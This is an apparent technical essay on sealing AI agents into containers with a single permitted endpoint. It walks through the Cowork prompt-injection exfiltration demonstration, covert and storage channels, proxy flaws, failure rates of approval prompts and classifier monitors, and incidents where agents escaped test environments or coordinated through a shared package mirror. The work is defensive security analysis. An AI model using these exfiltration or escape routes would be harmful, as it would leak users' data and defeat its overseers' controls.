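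*Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (2026) dates the narrower Codex rules to 20 May 2026, when developers added a way to decrypt requests to chosen hosts and match them by method, path and query (the extra values at the end of a web address). Before that, teams had to add their own proxy to limit which endpoints an agent could post to.

According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to control which external APIs*, each OpenShell rule lists the permitted destinations and the exact programs that may connect to them. A rule could let the harness reach the model while blocking an ordinary download tool. The program restriction helps less if the rule names a general-purpose program such as Python, because any script the agent writes in Python would also match.

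OpenShell can apply new network rules without restarting the sandbox, and NVIDIA suggests starting with a minimal policy and expanding it based on the log of denied connections. An agent that keeps trying a forbidden site will also put that site in the log, so someone still has to decide whether the task needs it.

GitHub's firewall sends web traffic through a proxy program called Squid and uses firewall rules on the host and in the container to stop programs from bypassing it. GitHub Next, the company's research group, argues that an attacker would have to defeat all three layers to get data out. This is true for destinations that aren't on the allowlist, but data can still leave through a permitted domain even when every layer works correctly. Path filtering narrows that gap. The firewall offers this feature, but it requires inspecting HTTPS traffic, according to the project's documentation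 as listed on Ecosyste.ms.

*Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) explains Foundry's rules using an agent that checks invoices as an example. The agent needs one finance service and one vendor service, but an invoice might contain an unfamiliar upload link. A check written into one of the agent's tools would miss a request from other code, so the policy applies to the whole hosted agent. The operator first runs the policy in Audit mode to see which calls the agent makes, then switches to Enforced mode and tests both a permitted and a forbidden destination.

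A Foundry policy with a default action of "deny" blocks nothing while it is in Audit mode. Even in Enforced mode, Foundry separately allows the connections its own platform needs. The application still handles its own authentication, so the network policy doesn't hide keys from the agent. Microsoft released these controls as a preview in September 2026 and says they are not intended for production use.

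Some of these tools let people make exceptions during a run. OpenAI says the Codex policy its own engineers use allows expected destinations and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones. Willison objects to approving every action by hand, because people soon start to approve everything without thinking. Codex can also send blocked network requests to a second model for review, but the restriction then depends partly on that model's judgement. A container meant to reach one endpoint needs no exceptions and can refuse all other connections automatically.

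### The proxy as trusted code

The proxy is another program that the operator has to trust. It holds the real key, has internet access and processes requests that a compromised agent may have written to exploit it. A bug in the proxy could expose the key or open a route to other destinations, even if the container works perfectly. *The ExploitGym Breakout* (2026) describes an incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two models got out of an isolated test environment partly through a flaw in a proxy.

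Anthropic's experience favours existing software, because the standard isolation tools held up and a home-made proxy failed. Its guide lists four options. Envoy can add keys to requests, Squid applies access rules, mitmproxy decrypts and inspects HTTPS traffic, and LiteLLM adds keys and limits the rate of model requests. These programs have had far more testing than a new proxy would, but each has many features that a single endpoint doesn't need, any of which could contain a flaw. The operator can reduce this risk by switching off unused features, setting a fixed destination and giving the proxy access only to the model service.

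The choice of socket also matters, because Docker's own socket controls every container on the machine. Anthropic warns that giving an agent access to it would effectively give the agent access to the host. Codex blocks all Unix sockets by default when its proxy is on, and the `dangerously_allow_all_unix_sockets` setting removes this protection.

The operator also has to decide what happens when the proxy or sandbox fails. With `--network none`, a crashed proxy leaves the agent with no connection, which is inconvenient but safe. As of May 2026, Claude Code's built-in sandbox was less cautious by default. If it couldn't start, for example because socat was missing, Claude Code displayed a warning and ran commands without a sandbox. An administrator could make it stop instead by setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true.

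## What the agent can still do and send through that connection

Claude Cowork could leak a user's files through a connection that its network rules allowed. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated this in its report *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. Cowork's virtual machine could reach only certain domains, including `api.anthropic.com`, which it needed to call the model.

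In the demonstration, a user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a file from the internet that looks like a set of helpful instructions for the agent. The file also contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. When the user asks for an analysis of the documents, the agent follows the hidden instructions and uses the attacker's key to upload a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers to Anthropic's file storage. The document ends up in the attacker's Anthropic account, and the attacker can then ask Claude about it. Cowork does not ask the user for approval at any point.

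PromptArmor ran this test on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injection better, but it uploaded customer records in a similar test. The weakness predates Cowork. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it in Claude's chat product, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged the report without fixing the problem. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the first detection to October 2025.

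The network restriction worked as designed. The proxy found the upload's destination on the allowlist and forwarded the upload. Anthropic later added another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that reads requests to the API and passes only those carrying the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects any key that came from a planted file. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic could not check the token on its own servers, because a Cowork request looks the same there as a request from any other program.

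This fix controls whose account a request uses. The rule in the previous section, which permits only `/v1/messages`, would have blocked the upload regardless of the key, because it limits which function a request can use. An operator can apply both. Because Anthropic's proxy runs inside the virtual machine, code that took full control of the machine might be able to interfere with it.

This case led Anthropic's engineers to treat each allowlist entry as permission to use every function it makes reachable. When they allowed `api.anthropic.com`, they also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

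### Questions to ask about an endpoint

Before adding a service to the allowlist, an operator can ask what an agent trying to cause harm could do with it.

If the service can fetch other addresses, the container can reach those addresses indirectly. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation describes one such feature, which retrieves web pages and PDFs for the model from Anthropic's side. A web address can itself contain data, which the site's owner may keep. Anthropic therefore warns against using the tool where Claude handles untrusted material alongside sensitive data. The tool accepts only addresses of up to 250 characters that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or a search result. Anthropic says some risk remains and suggests limiting the tool to known domains or turning it off. The limits help less when hostile code has taken over the container,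 because the harness that writes the conversation runs there too.

Like provider-run searches, these fetches bypass the customer's network rules. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* calls this gap in Cowork "documented but easy to miss".

An ordinary model request can also cause a fetch. According to Anthropic's *PDF support* page, a request to `/v1/messages` can include a PDF's URL instead of the file, and Anthropic allows the same for images. A proxy that checks only the path would let these requests through, so the proxy also has to read the body and reject any document or image given by URL. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services that also offer Claude, accept PDFs only as data inside the request, so an operator using either one doesn't need a rule against PDF URLs.

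Storage creates a different problem, because one person can leave data there for another to collect. Anthropic's *Files API* guide warns that anyone with a key for a workspace, which is a subdivision of a customer's account, can use the files uploaded to it. Uploaded files can't be downloaded, but anyone with such a key can have the model read them, as the attacker did in the Cowork demonstration. Anthropic recommends a separate workspace for each group whose data must stay apart, and an organisation can have up to 100. Uploaded files are also not eligible for zero data retention, an arrangement some customers use so that Anthropic doesn't keep their data.

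The operator should also find out what credentials the service holds and who else uses it. A service with a powerful key or its own internet access may do things for an agent that the agent can't do alone. If several agents share the service, one may be able to leave messages or files for the rest. If they also share a credential, the operator can't tell which agent sent a request or cut off one without cutting off all. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, many agents used a shared credential on one package mirror (a company's own copy of public software libraries), left each other notes on it and eventually got out to the internet through it.

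The table applies the questions to four candidates. The answers describe typical setups, and particular products may differ. A code host is a service, such as GitHub, where people store software projects and work on them together.

| Question | Bare model call | Model API with file storage and web search | Package mirror | Code host |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can it fetch other addresses? | Only if a request may name a document or image by web address | Yes, from the provider's machines | Often, to get packages it doesn't have yet | Often, through imports and automated jobs |
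| Does it store data others can read? | The provider may keep requests, but other customers can't read them | Yes, for every key in the workspace | Yes, if agents can write to it | Yes, and some of it is public |
| Does it hold powerful credentials? | The API key, which can spend money | The same key, which now also opens stored files | Often passwords for other package sources | Tokens that can change code or start jobs |
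| Does it serve several agents at once? | Yes, but each request brings its own conversation | Yes, and agents in one workspace share files | Usually, as one mirror serves a whole company | Yes, along with outside users |
| Can callers be told apart? | At the proxy, with a token for each session | At the proxy, or with a workspace for each group | Only if each agent has its own login | By account, but not if agents share one |

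A bare model call is the safest option, provided the proxy rejects web addresses in the request body and turns off the provider's own tools. An agent can still misuse the call, but it can't leave data in the service for a stranger to retrieve.

A package mirror is usually a large program with many functions and a connection to the internet. Its risks are easy to underestimate because agents only use it to download packages. An operator can reduce most of these risks by making the mirror read-only and giving each agent its own login, although a flaw in the mirror's software could still defeat both measures.

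A code host is the hardest of the four to make safe because people use it to store and publish whatever they like. In May 2026, agents at OpenAI created a repository and a small web application on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. If the task only needs code from one project, allowing only downloads from that project is much safer than allowing access to the whole site, and copying the project into the container beforehand is safer still.

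### What the permitted requests contain

Even the narrowest rule lets the agent send its conversation to the model provider, including every file it opens, every command it runs and the output of those commands. No container or proxy setting can prevent this without stopping the agent from working.

Many companies find it acceptable for the agent to send data to the API provider, because they already have a contract with the provider and are mainly worried about strangers getting the data. A hospital that may not share patient records with an outside company needs a different solution, such as removing the records before the agent starts or running a model on its own machines and making that the permitted endpoint.

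Requests that the agent's commands send through the relay can contain instructions that never appear in the harness's record of the session. A program could get help this way with a task that the harness would otherwise have shown to a supervisor. The proxy's log would contain the request, so it is worth comparing the two records after a suspicious run.

Some proxies search outgoing requests for passwords and keys. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) tests this as part of a system for confining coding agents. The paper assumes that an attacker already controls everything in the agent's sandbox, including the model. The agent can access files, programs and the network only through a separate program called a broker, which checks each request against a policy and scans outgoing web requests for text that looks like a private key or an access token.

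Commey ran 74 attacks against the system and checked whether each had reached its goal, for example by looking at what arrived at the destination. A list of approved tools alone let through 66 attacks. Adding a typical command sandbox reduced that to 56. Commey's broker let through two and held another 14 for a person to review. Both successful attacks disguised a secret and sent it to an endpoint that the policy allowed.

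Commey wrote both the defence and the attacks, and ran them as scripted requests on one small Python project, so two out of 74 is a poor guide to how often real attackers would succeed. The defence failed twice because a scanner can recognise a key in its usual form, but an agent that can read the key can rewrite it in endless other forms. Commey excludes this kind of leak from the system's guarantees, and suggests tracking sensitive data from the moment the agent reads it, or never giving one agent both sensitive data and a way to send it out.

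A disguised secret is useful to an attacker only if they can read it where it arrives. If the permitted endpoint is a public code host, anyone could read it. A bare model call under the operator's own key sends the secret only to the provider and any logs the operator keeps, so an outside attacker would also need access to one of those. This is a large part of why a single model endpoint is safer than a single endpoint of another kind.

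### The finished work

An agent's work eventually leaves the container without using the network. Someone merges the code, opens the spreadsheet or acts on the report. That person's computer usually has an ordinary internet connection and more access than the agent had.

Researchers at the security company Pillar found this problem in four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, and almost never had to break the sandbox itself. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, three vendors released fixes, while Google downgraded the two reports about its products.

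These cases mostly concern sandboxes on a developer's computer, where the agent and the developer's other programs share a project folder. The same thing can happen more slowly with a sealed container on a server. If the agent adds a harmful step to the project's build instructions, the step does nothing in the container but runs when a developer copies the project out and builds it.

Commey's system has a list of files that other programs are known to run automatically, such as the settings of some code editors, and requires approval before an agent changes them. Someone has to keep the list up to date, since an unfamiliar kind of settings file isn't covered until it is added. The list can't include tests and build files, which also run, because developers expect a coding agent to edit them. For those, Commey sees no alternative to having someone review the changes.

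An operator can delay the danger by building and testing the agent's work in another restricted container. This catches a program that tries to connect to the internet immediately, but not one that waits until the software is in use.

An agent's output can also do harm if nobody runs it but somebody believes it. Suppose a company asks a sealed agent to compare bids from suppliers, and an attacker has hidden instructions in one of the bids. The agent could recommend the attacker's company and give plausible reasons. If the company accepts the recommendation, it will pay the attacker itself, without the agent making any forbidden connection.

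In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson observes that a customer running someone else's program can use wrong results as evidence, but will generally see no sign that the program has leaked their data.

### The confinement problem

Lampson's paper describes the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from passing on the data it works with. A customer gives private data to a service, a program owned by someone else. The service has to return a result without revealing the data to the service's owner. With an agent, the operator corresponds to the customer and the agent to the service, although the person trying to get the data may be an attacker with no connection to the agent's maker.

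In one of Lampson's examples, a service could leak a customer's data through its bill. The service's owner has to receive a copy to get paid, and the service could choose the exact amount so that its digits encode part of the data. A strict format for bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To stop it completely, Lampson proposed letting the customer calculate the bill from published prices, with the service free to refuse the job if the amount was wrong.

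Lampson sorted the ways out into three groups, and each has a counterpart in a container with one permitted endpoint:

- **Storage channels** are places where the program can write and an outsider can read. File storage behind the model API is one.
- **Legitimate channels** are meant to carry information to the outsider, as the bill does. For an agent, this is the text of its permitted requests.
- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information at all. Lampson's example is a program that slows the computer down in a pattern that another program can notice. An agent's counterpart is the timing of its requests.

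Lampson proposed that a confined program may call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. He rejected the simplest rule, forbidding all calls to other programs, as impractical, because even a harmless-looking request to the operating system can leak information. An agent's operator usually can't confine the service behind the endpoint, because it runs on somebody else's computers. Under Lampson's rule, the operator therefore has to decide whether to trust the endpoint with everything the agent knows.

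A confined program also must not keep any data between runs, or it could collect data in one run and pass it on in another. An operator can meet this condition by destroying the container after each run, as long as the endpoint doesn't store anything for the next one.

Closing all the covert channels can take a lot of resources, so for customers who can accept a small leak, Lampson suggested limiting how much the channels can carry instead. Two years later, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, the engineer Steven Lipner concluded that a system could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing the covert ones would slow it down unreasonably.

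*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, takes much the same position. The remaining channels it lists include the time between requests, the length of an output, whether the agent makes a request at all, and which of several equally good wordings it chooses for an answer. The design releases requests in batches at fixed times, pads outputs to standard sizes and, for sensitive work, restricts answers to fixed templates. These measures are meant to shrink the channels until they are hard to use and easy to monitor, but according to the paper, the channels can't be removed.

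Fixed templates would suit an agent that approves or rejects invoices, but they would make a coding agent useless, since its requests to the model have to contain whatever code it is working on.

The strictest standard for such systems is non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It divides a system's inputs and outputs into secret and public ones. The system meets the standard if the same public inputs always produce the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs are. If an agent ran the same task twice, with a different password in one of the files each time, an outsider who saw everything that left the container would have to see no difference between the runs.

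An agent that sends its files to a model provider fails this test if the provider counts as an outsider. If only strangers count as outsiders, a bare model call comes much closer to passing, because strangers can't read the requests. Someone watching the network might still notice their size and timing.

Non-interference is also hard to apply to the agent's finished work. *GIF* (2026), a paper on tracking information through language models, argues that the standard is too strict for agents because any piece of text may slightly affect everything the model writes afterwards. Banning all such influence would block almost all useful output. The paper proposes measuring the influence instead, by slightly changing the model's internal representation of a passage and seeing how much the probabilities of the model's next words change. A large change would trigger the policy. An operator would then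 have to decide how much influence is acceptable, which depends on how much harm a small leak can do.

### How much a rate limit helps

Limiting how much data can leave the container each second is a simple version of Lampson's less demanding option, which is to bound a leak rather than block it. If the proxy allows 10 kB a second, a terabyte would take about 3.2 years to leave, but a 50 kB file of secrets would take 5 seconds.

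The table also includes a much slower case, in which the proxy has somehow blocked every ordinary leak and the agent can hide only one bit in each request. The agent makes 30 requests a minute, the limit in the example policy from the previous section.

| What leaves | At 10 kB a second | At one hidden bit per request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 32-byte key | 0.003 seconds | About 9 minutes |
| A 50 kB file of secrets | 5 seconds | About 9 days |
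| A 1 GB database | About 28 hours | About 500 years |
| A 1 TB archive | About 3.2 years | About 500,000 years |

Rate limits therefore work well for data that is valuable because there is a lot of it, such as a large customer database or years of company email. Even if nobody notices the leak on the first day, the attacker gets only a small fraction of the data that day. A cap on the session's total, as suggested earlier, stops the attacker from getting the rest by waiting.

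Limits on how much data the agent can send do almost nothing to protect passwords and keys. A 50 kB file can hold more than a thousand 40-character keys. Even a channel that carries one bit per request can leak a strong key in less time than many coding tasks take.

The cap also has to leave enough bandwidth for ordinary work. Anthropic estimates that a 10 kB web page takes up about 2,500 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), or roughly four bytes per token. A long conversation of 100,000 tokens would then be about 400 kB. At 10 kB a second, the harness would need 40 seconds to send the conversation, and it has to resend it at every step. An agent that took 500 steps at that length would spend more than five hours just sending requests, whereas the patching benchmark described earlier gave its agents half an hour for the entire job.

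The example policy's limits, which together allow 1 MB a second, would be high enough for this work, but they would also let the agent send out a terabyte in less than 12 days. A proxy could instead compare each request with the one before it and count only the new text. A coding agent might add a few kilobytes at each step, so the operator could set a much lower limit without slowing it down. The proxy would have to keep a copy of the conversation, which would also need protecting.

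Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting how much information leaks may not limit the harm. Unlike an ordinary program that leaks data by accident, a capable agent could work out which fact would do the most damage and send only that. One bit is enough to reveal whether a person has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan.

The argument is theoretical and assumes a recipient who already knows what the bit refers to. According to Schroeder de Witt, a rate limit does bound the harm if the sender isn't choosing what to leak, if sender and recipient have no shared understanding of which fact matters, or if the channel is too small to carry even the most damaging fact. A practical limit can meet the last condition when the harm is spread across a large amount of data, but not when the harm comes from revealing a single yes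 or no.

To protect a small secret, then, the operator has to rely on where the secret is kept and who can read what the agent sends to the endpoint. A key can't leak from the container if the proxy adds it after the request has left. A diagnosis that the agent needs for its work has to be in the container, so it is protected only if no one except the provider can read what the agent sends to the permitted endpoint.

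## Why one connection is easier to reason about than many

An operator can work out what might leak through a permitted endpoint without knowing what the agent will try to do. The main argument for a container with one connection depends on this. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Over the network, the agent can affect only what it can reach.
2. The agent can reach only the permitted endpoint and whatever that endpoint can reach.
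3. To limit the harm the agent can do over the network, the operator therefore needs a description of the endpoint, not a prediction of the agent.

Reaching something includes reaching it indirectly, such as by having a service fetch a web page. With this definition, the first premise is hard to dispute. The second premise is about how a particular container is set up, so it can be false, but the operator can check it. The conclusion is useful because nobody can list everything a language model might write, but anyone can look up a model API's functions in its documentation.

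### The reachable set

According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in agents, some researchers define blast radius as the set of all resources that a subject can access in a graph of permissions. Let R(x) stand for everything that x can reach, directly or through something else. If the container's only permitted endpoint is e, then over the network:

```
R(agent) = {e} ∪ R(e)
```

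The agent can reach the endpoint and, through it, everything the endpoint can reach. An older rule, from Lampson, controls this indirect access by allowing a confined program to call only programs that are trusted or also confined.

For a bare model call, R(e) is close to empty, because the provider's machines only compute a reply and send it back. If a request can include a document's web address for the provider to fetch, R(e) grows to include much of the public web. If e is a general-purpose web proxy, R(e) is practically the whole internet, even with only one entry on the allowlist. A short allowlist can therefore still be unsafe, but an operator has time to examine a single endpoint properly.

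A longer list of allowed domains has many more entries to examine. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) tested coding agents under security policies like those companies enforce. The strictest policy let the agents reach a fixed list of 205 domains, and every agent still completed fewer tasks than without restrictions. Agents that install a lot of software may well need a list this long.

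If an operator asks the previous section's five questions about each destination, one endpoint requires five answers and the 205 domains require 1,025, even if each domain offers only one endpoint. If the operator has a 99% chance of judging each domain correctly, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of judging all 205 correctly is about 13%.

Judging each domain separately is not enough, because two harmless services can be harmful together. For example, an allowlist might include a private document store that the agent can only read and a public notice board where it can only post. Neither service alone lets the agent leak the documents, but an agent that can reach both can read them from the store and publish them on the board.

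*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result individually may be able to reach it by combining their capabilities. The smallest example needs only three capabilities and a rule that the first two together produce the third. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades; the paper adds a way to calculate them. The method starts with an agent's capabilities, adds everything they make possible under the rules, and repeats until nothing new appears.

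A computer can do this quickly once someone has written down the rules. Someone writing rules for 205 domains would have 20,910 pairs to consider before looking at groups of three. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks in which agents used several tools, and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. This figure doesn't measure how often such combinations are dangerous.

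A single endpoint reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the agent can combine the endpoint's functions with material in the container. The Cowork leak needed both the upload function and the attacker's key. Anyone who calculated R(e) assuming that the agent would use only its owner's key would have missed the leak. It is safer to assume that the agent may send any request, with any key it might find.

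Removing a domain from an allowlist can't give an agent access to anything new, so the operator doesn't need to test for new paths. *Bounded Agents* (2026) formally proves a similar result for agents that delegate work to other agents. It assigns each resource a damage score and each agent a damage budget. An agent's maximum blast radius is the set of resources that its permissions cover and its remaining budget allows. If each agent in the chain passes on no more permissions or budget than it has, the blast radius can't grow from one agent to the next.

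### What a model usually does

With a network restriction, no program in the container can connect to anything except the proxy, whatever text the model produces. Training, monitoring and approval prompts only support claims about what a model, or the person supervising it, usually does. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) similarly distinguishes deterministic defences from probabilistic ones.

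*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that security can't rest only on claims about how a model usually behaves. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and enforcing limits outside it. The limits should then hold whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own goals. In support, the paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents and shows how better system design could have stopped them, but it doesn't show how often a well-designed system would fail.

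Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how well people and models supervise agents. Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before most actions. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the actions instead. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. One of the classifier's tasks is to stop overeager actions, where the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it found. Some of the figures in the table come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The prompt injection figures come from the company's account of how it contains its products.

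| Measurement | Result | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission prompts that users approve | 93%, or 97% in the August 2026 article | Claude Code usage data |
| Overeager actions that auto mode catches | About 83% | 52 real cases |
| Attempts to send data out that auto mode catches | 94.3% | 1,000 synthetic cases |
| Prompt injection success on one attempt | About 0.1% | Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan |
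| Prompt injection success after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts | About 5–6% | The same model and benchmark |

Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't measure how often people fail to catch a dangerous one. To measure that directly, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but the decline over a session suggests that people pay less attention as they see more prompts.

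The 83% figure for overeager actions comes from only 52 cases, so the usual margin of error puts the true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The result also depends heavily on which cases the testers choose. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of auto mode, used tasks where the user's aim was clear but the scope or the risk was not, such as a request to clean up old branches of a project. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions in that test, or 81%. This was partly because the classifier doesn't check the agent's edits to project files, but it still missed about 70% of the actions it did check.

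Auto mode missed 11%, 17% and 81% of dangerous actions in three tests. The tests covered different versions and kinds of task, so all three figures could be accurate. An operator who wants to use one of these figures has to guess which test most resembles the work the agent will do.

### How small risks add up

An attack that succeeds once in a thousand attempts sounds rare, but an agent that runs all day may meet many attacks. If each exposure has a probability p of success and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is:

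```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With p at 0.1%, the chance is about 9.5% after 100 exposures and 63% after 1,000. An exposure is one piece of text that contains an attack, so an agent that mostly reads its owner's code may take years to reach 1,000. An agent that handles email from the public could reach that number much sooner.

The independence assumption is only approximate. The formula predicts 9.5% after 100 attempts, but Anthropic measured 5–6%. One likely reason is that some targets resist every variation of an attack, so an attempt is more likely to fail if earlier ones did. If each further batch of 100 attempts carried the same 5–6% risk, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 would be about 40–46%. This is below the formula's 63%, but still far too high if a single success would expose a company's customer records.

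Newer models do better. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three more recent Claude models running in auto mode. Even if the attempts were independent, this result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The attacks were optimised against an older model, so attacks tailored to the newer ones might succeed more often. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

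Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, reaches a similar view after running a commercial agent that operates a web browser. Detecting attacks usually makes them less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate any type of attack. For an agent with access to someone's bank, email and employer's systems, Vardanyan considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable and recommends enforcing the limits in ordinary code.

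Repeated attempts don't make a working network block more likely to fail. If the container has no route to an attacker's server, every attempt to connect fails for the same reason. A more persuasive attack doesn't help, because the kernel checks only the connection's destination, not the agent's reason for making it.

Limiting a container to one connection also blocks ways of leaking data that nobody thought of. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but allowed one ordinary diagnostic command without asking, which an attacker could use to leak secrets. A container without outside network access would have stopped the leak.

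### Fewer decisions for people

A firm boundary also leaves people with fewer decisions to make. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox for Claude Code's commands cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The sandbox limits both the files and the network addresses that a command can reach, so developers no longer have to approve every command that stays within those limits.

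The 84% figure counts prompts and doesn't measure safety, but the tester study suggests that people who see fewer prompts are more likely to read them. That sandbox still asks the user about unfamiliar domains, so a container with one fixed endpoint is better suited to an agent that runs unattended overnight.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that researchers undervalue deterministic defences when they measure only how many tasks an agent completes, and proposes autonomy as a better measure of what these defences offer. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, suggest that isolation also simplifies the agent's job by removing irrelevant material and dangerous options from its surroundings.

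### Design principles from 1975

Computer scientists first worked out much of this reasoning for ordinary programs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles for computers with many users, and several of them apply directly to a restricted container.

Under the principle of least privilege, every program gets only the access it needs for its job. If the project and its tools are already in the container, the agent needs the network only to reach the model, so it gets one endpoint. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that this limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. An investigator who suspects that an agent leaked data over the network can start with one proxy and one service instead of 205.

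Complete mediation means checking every access. This is easier when the container has only one exit, because every request passes through the same proxy. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a security system for coding agents, splits the check into two layers. The operating system allows connections only within the agent's environment and to the proxy. The proxy passes on the method, web address and body of each request so that AgentBouncer can decide whether to allow it. The check also has to cover every program the agent starts. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, each new program inherited the same restrictions, so the agent couldn't escape them by launching another one.

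Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective parts small and simple. A mistake that opens an unwanted path doesn't show up in normal use, because ordinary users don't try forbidden paths. Someone has to find it by inspecting the design, which is practical only if there isn't too much to inspect. The parts that have to work correctly are called the trusted computing base. In a restricted container, it includes the kernel, the container software and the proxy, along with their settings. It doesn't include the model, which is the hardest part to inspect, but the kernel is still very large.

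Operators use default deny because it follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. If an operator forgets to allow a service that the agent needs, the task fails and somebody notices, whereas everything appears to work if the operator forgets to block a dangerous service.

In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) planted eight holes in a trading application, each of which let some part of it reach something it shouldn't. The existing check searched for forbidden text and found two of the holes. A new check compared everything each part could reach with a list of what it was allowed to reach, and found all eight. Takashita built the application, the new check and the holes, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the check would work on other software. Takashita also listed a coding agent's tools and found that removing every tool named for a particular effect still left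 five of ten effects possible through the command line. A list of forbidden tools therefore gives much weaker protection than a limit on what the command line can reach.

### What the argument takes for granted

Saltzer and Schroeder warn that it is hard to prove that a system prevents all unauthorised use, because the proof has to account for every possible threat. They add that people who focus narrowly on protections that look unbeatable may trust the whole system too much. The argument for a single connection carries this risk, because it holds only if the block is in force, the operator understands the endpoint and someone handles the agent's output safely.

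If the block is not in force, the agent may be able to reach the whole internet. Unlike a faulty classifier, which still catches some bad actions, a missing firewall rule catches none. Blocks can also fail without any visible sign, so Davidovich and colleagues' system tests every restriction before each run and doesn't start the agent if a test fails.

The network block may still be misconfigured, but the operator can test the configuration in advance. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the block is off without anyone knowing, and a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks fools the agent. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 0.6%, so it makes sense to keep the training and monitoring even when the container is well sealed.

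The operator also has to understand the endpoint, including anything it can do by accident. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains the July 2026 incident at OpenAI using principles much like those Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. The package service could make outside requests for the agents, so R(e) was much more than a collection of software packages. Blocking the agents' direct connections therefore did not achieve complete mediation, and the service gave them wider network access than their tasks needed, contrary to least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism covers the notes that the agents left each other, since any facility that several users share may carry information between them.

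This premise means that the operator still has to predict, to some extent, what the agent will do. A flaw in the endpoint enlarges R(e) even if nobody knows about it, and a more capable agent is more likely to find it. An operator who knows that a service probably has flaws, but expects the agent not to find them, is guessing at the agent's abilities.

An endpoint can also change after the operator has examined it. Anthropic's engineers point out that a remote tool's owner can alter it at any time after a customer approves it. Past logs can't rule out other paths, because they show only the ones an agent has used.

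Takashita illustrates the difference with a simulated network of 16,384 nodes, in which the links between nodes switch on and off on a fixed schedule. An observer would see no link between the two halves of the network 93% of the time, but a defender would have to block 8,192 links to keep them apart permanently. Takashita designed this network to make observation misleading. On real internet data, the gap between a single observation and two years of them was at most about twofold. Still, a service that rarely contacts other sites could look isolated to anyone who watched it for a day.

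The last assumption is that someone handles the agent's output safely. Because the finished work leaves the container by another route, the full formula would be:

```
R(agent) = {e} ∪ R(e) ∪ R(whatever runs or trusts the output)
```

The network restriction does not affect the last term. Similarly, Takashita counted six ways a coding agent could carry something over to its next session and found that cutting off the network would have closed none of them. An operator needs separate measures for these paths.

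### Does the burden only move?

One objection is that the restriction only moves the burden from the agent to the proxy and the endpoint. Someone still has to write the proxy's rules, keep its software secure and find out what the endpoint does. This work is not trivial, since the proxy was the part of Anthropic's containment that failed.

Restricting the network shifts the burden to the proxy, but a proxy is much easier to check than a model. A proxy that permits one endpoint can have a policy that fits on half a page. An engineer can read it, send a forbidden request and see whether the proxy refuses it. A language model has no equivalent document covering what it will do with every possible input. The network rule also stays the same when a company replaces its model, whereas the company has to measure the new model's resistance to attacks again.

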